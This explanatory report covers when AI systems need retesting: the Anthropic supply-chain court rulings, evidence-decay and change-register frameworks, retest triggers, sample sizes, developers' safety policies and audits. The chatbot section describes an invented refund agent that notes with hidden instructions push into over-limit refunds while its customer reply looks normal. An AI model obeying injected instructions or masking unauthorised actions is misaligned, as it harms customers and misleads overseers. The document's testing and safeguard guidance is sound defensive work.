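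In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Judge Rita Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found no real basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). That case involved a broader law from 2018, under which a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, the majority held, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but reasoned that the department would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through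 training. Judge Gregory Katsas had raised the issue of future versions at the hearing in May, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. CCIA is a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and its members have an interest in setting their own contract terms.

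The ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on limits that the department rejects. Competition had already weakened Anthropic's position, since Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. For these limits to hold whichever supplier wins the contract, Congress would have to write them into law.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

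## When an evaluation should lapse and testing begin again

If AI can be "totally different" in three months, as Judge Katsas said at the Anthropic hearing, a test of it may go out of date just as quickly. An update can make the test result less reliable immediately. The result can also become less reliable gradually, as staff come to trust the system's alerts and stop checking them.

### Confidence that runs down

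*The AI Evaluability Gap* proposes that an organisation should certify a system again when its evidence no longer adequately supports a decision such as keeping the system running. The organisation rates that support from 0 to 1 and sets a minimum rating in advance, which is higher where mistakes could hurt people. If the rating falls below the minimum, the organisation has to gather new evidence, add safeguards or put off the decision.

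The rating applies to the evidence about a system, not to the system itself. In the paper's example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with and without the model, and it also records when doctors override the model. The other has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can be much more confident in defending its decision to use the model.

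Without new evidence, the rating falls. The paper illustrates this with exponential decay:

confidence after *t* years = starting confidence × e^(−λ*t*)

Here λ is the rate at which the evidence ages. Suppose an organisation starts with a rating of 0.95 and sets a minimum of 0.80. If λ is 0.1 a year, the rating reaches the minimum after about 21 months. If λ is 1, it takes about two months.

The paper specifies the decision rule but does not give values for λ or the minimum, or a method for calculating the rating. It also does not test whether the approach leads to better decisions. It presents the smooth curve only as an illustration, because evidence often loses its relevance suddenly. Until someone can estimate λ for a real system, an expiry date and a list of events that require an earlier test would serve much the same purpose.

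### Invalidating only what a change affects

Discarding every result after every change would make testing endless. *R-BED* instead proposes a register in which each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, the prompt, a tool or a permission. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed component:

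| Size of change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Have a person check that the evidence still holds | Just record the change | Just record the change |
| Minor | Repeat the test | Have a person check that the evidence still holds | Just record the change |
| Major | Stop relying on the evidence | Repeat the test | Have a person check that the evidence still holds |

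Evidence that is due for a repeat test can support the existing use until a deadline, but it cannot justify expanding that use. Once the organisation has to stop relying on the evidence, the claim it supported counts as unresolved again.

The framework's worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A small edit to the agent's prompt affects none of the four records in the register. A major model change invalidates the evidence that the agent cannot complete refunds above its limit, but it does not affect a record that does not depend on the model.

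The organisation itself decides whether a change is minor or major, and it has a reason to choose minor. If a record lists no dependencies, any change bigger than a patch forces a retest, which discourages leaving the list blank. But if a record lists one component and omits another, a change to the omitted one may not trigger a retest. Many patches can also add up to a large change, which the table does not model.

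*R-BED* sets out its records and rules in detail, and a script reproduces the figures in its example. But we don't know whether the method works. Nobody has tested any of its seven hypotheses, one of which is that teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. *R-BED* appears to share an author, Vishal Srivastava, with *The AI Evaluability Gap*, so the two proposals are not independent support for each other.

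### Events that should prompt a new test

A *re-evaluation trigger* is a change or event that obliges the operator to test a system again before continuing or expanding its use. The law defines some triggers, such as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, but an operator needs a longer list. The components in *R-BED*'s table are mostly technical, so the list also has to cover places and people. Often a small test is enough:

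| Trigger | Example | Cheapest adequate test |
|---|---|---|
| New place | Crowd-counting software moves from a festival to a station | Run it there without showing staff the alerts, then have people check the alerts and a random sample of other footage |
| New user group | Council staff take over from police | Plant test cases in a normal shift and record what the new staff do |
| New purpose | The crowd counter starts flagging fights | Test the new task in full, because the old results hardly bear on it |
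| New data link | A chatbot gains access to residents' files | Try repeatedly to make it reveal or change the wrong file |
| Model update | The supplier installs a new version | Run both versions on the same recent cases and have people check those where they disagree |
| Altered threshold | Staff lower it to miss fewer cases | Recalculate the error rates from stored scores for cases with known answers |
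| Elapsed time | A year passes without any known change | Have people grade a random sample of recent cases without seeing the software's answers |
| Incident | The software misses a fire | Reproduce the failure, then test the repair on that case and similar ones |

Comparing two versions saves a lot of work because people need to review only the cases where they disagree. If the versions agree on 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, people review the other 20, and the versions' accuracy on the full 1,000 differs by at most two percentage points. The comparison does not show whether either version is good, so it is adequate only if the old version passed a proper local test.

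The threshold check requires scores for cases that raised no alert. The Metropolitan Police's software deletes unmatched faces, so the force would need footage of volunteers, like the footage used in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

### How many cases a new site needs

Suppose a supplier claims that its eye-screening software misses 5% of patients with severe disease. A clinic in a new region wants to be 95% confident that the miss rate there is below 10%. The smallest test that can show this uses 29 patients with severe disease, and the software must detect all of them. Software with a 10% miss rate would pass this test only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹).

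However, software that really does miss 5% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, so the clinic would usually reject a system that was as good as the supplier claimed. A larger test can allow some misses:

| Patients with severe disease | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the software misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% |

In every row, software that misses 10% has just under a 5% chance of passing. The clinic should choose the row before it starts, because beginning with 29 patients and adding more until the software passes gives a bad system several chances to pass.

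If 4% of patients have severe disease, the clinic has to examine about 4,500 people to find 179 who have it. It could save time by using stored photographs of local patients whose diagnosis it already knows, provided the photographs came from the cameras now in use. The calculation assumes that cases are independent, so photographs of both eyes of the same patient should not count as two cases.

Showing that errors are rarer requires a much larger test. According to *R-BED*, an evaluator needs 299 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

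### How a chatbot becomes an agent

These tests are harder to design for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that teachers who plan lessons with a model use it very differently from software developers. An average score for both groups can hide a serious problem in one of them. Developers also update these models often, and an organisation can add tools or permissions after testing.

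Suppose a council runs a pilot of a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. Staff check 300 answers and find 285 correct. The council then extends the pilot and gradually adds to it:

| Month | What the chatbot can do | What can now go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer questions from public leaflets | A resident gets bad advice |
| 4 | Read a resident's file after login | It reveals someone else's file |
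| 7 | Change bank details with staff approval | Staff approve a wrong change without looking |
| 10 | Change bank details without approval | A payment goes to a stranger |

The model is the same in every row, so no new release has prompted anyone to test the chatbot again. But by month 10 it is an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing any update that could increase risk, including wider access to external tools, before it is launched. The same advice makes sense for a council.

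Checking another 300 answers in month 10 might again find 285 correct and still miss unauthorized actions. In *R-BED*'s invented results for a refund agent, three of 20 notes with hidden instructions made the agent attempt a refund above its limit, and its reply to the customer could still look normal. The company then added a check on its server that blocks such refunds whatever the model does. None of 60 forced attempts got past it, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. That result may be acceptable for a small pilot, but it is far too weak for a system that changes thousands of people's bank details.

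*R-BED* also sorts an agent's actions by how easily someone can undo them. The council could use this as a simple trigger and test the chatbot again whenever it gains an action that is harder to undo than those it already has.

### What AI developers promise to retest

Developers' own safety policies would probably not require a new test of the council's chatbot. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies deal with how often to evaluate a model, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The main rules of these three are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

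| Developer | Standard timing | What prompts further assessment | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | Catastrophes, for example from biological weapons or sabotage by AI |
| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Further training, riskier uses or integrations, or a serious incident | Severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
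| Google | An assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model | A later version with capability gains that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Severe or significant harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or misaligned AI |

A second OpenAI policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), comes closer to covering a change of use. It requires an assessment when a significant change in deployment conditions, such as a major new feature, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. But the requirement holds only if the model might plausibly reach a capability level that creates a risk of severe harm, which the policy defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

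A chatbot that sends a few hundred benefit payments to the wrong accounts would be a scandal for the council but would fall far short of these levels. OpenAI also considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, and the council changed only what the model was allowed to do.

These limits are deliberate, as the companies wrote the policies for extreme dangers and have other rules for ordinary ones, such as Anthropic's usage policy. A developer may also not know that a customer has let its chatbot change bank details. The council does know, so it is the obvious body to arrange the test.

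### Audits after release

The people with the best access to a system are usually the least independent. Vadlamani and colleagues describe internal teams that can examine everything, trusted outside auditors and regulators with partial or full access, and researchers who can only submit inputs and study outputs. Even this last kind of testing is impossible for many camera systems, because a passer-by cannot see whether the software raised an alert.

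Even with good access, auditors still need a standard for what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. The standard needs to be agreed before an audit starts, because otherwise each side can choose the one that suits it.

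Repeated testing can take a moderate amount of work for a large programme. In the Indian eye-screening service, three doctors each graded about 400 random images a quarter, or 4,800 gradings a year in total. At one minute each, these would take 80 hours of specialists' time. That is little work for a service that had screened 600,000 people but a lot for a single clinic, so small operators would do better to share an auditor.

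Anthropic's policy sets fairly strict independence rules for external reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. The company must commission a full external review when a risk report covers a model that could automate AI research and when the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request one.

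The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, and the board and the trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Developers sometimes stop a system themselves. OpenAI says it paused a limited deployment after monitoring revealed problems, built new evaluations based on those problems, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. A pilot should work this way, though this account comes from the company that made all the decisions.

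Some proposals would give outsiders more power. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI laboratories. Neither would help much with a council chatbot or a station camera.

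For those, the original permission could name someone outside the project, such as the council's auditor, who can order a stop. It could also expire unless the system passes a new test, so that nobody has to give the order. A sudden shutdown can cause harm, for example if a hospital no longer has the staff to do the work by hand, so the operator should return to the last tested configuration where possible. The council, for instance, could remove the chatbot's access to files and let it keep answering questions from leaflets.

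### Keeping retesting affordable

Critics can reasonably object that nobody can afford to retest software after every change. If a supplier releases 24 updates a year and a full local test costs €40,000, testing every update in full would cost €960,000 a year. Many operators would give up the system or stop installing updates, including security fixes.

Matching the amount of testing to the size of each change reduces the cost. If 20 of the updates are patches that need a €200 automated check, three are minor changes that need a €4,000 test and one needs the full test, the total is €56,000. Developers already do something similar. OpenAI may run "light touch" evaluations when it updates a model or suspects that its risks have changed, and Google uses lightweight tests to decide whether a new version needs a full assessment.

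Small losses can add up. If each of the 20 patches lowers sensitivity by half a percentage point, checks of individual patches are likely to miss the change, but sensitivity will be ten points lower by the end of the year. Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the version just before it. Any operator can do the same by keeping the old results and a set of test cases. The operator and supplier should also agree on the size categories and pass marks before the first update, as the makers of some medical software do in their change control plans.

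Operators who cannot afford even the small tests can keep a system where it was tested, with the same staff, settings and permissions, and pay only for a periodic sample and checks on necessary updates. This puts most of the cost on operators who expand a system's use. In an emergency, an operator may have to expand use before testing, but it can have people check every alert until the results arrive.
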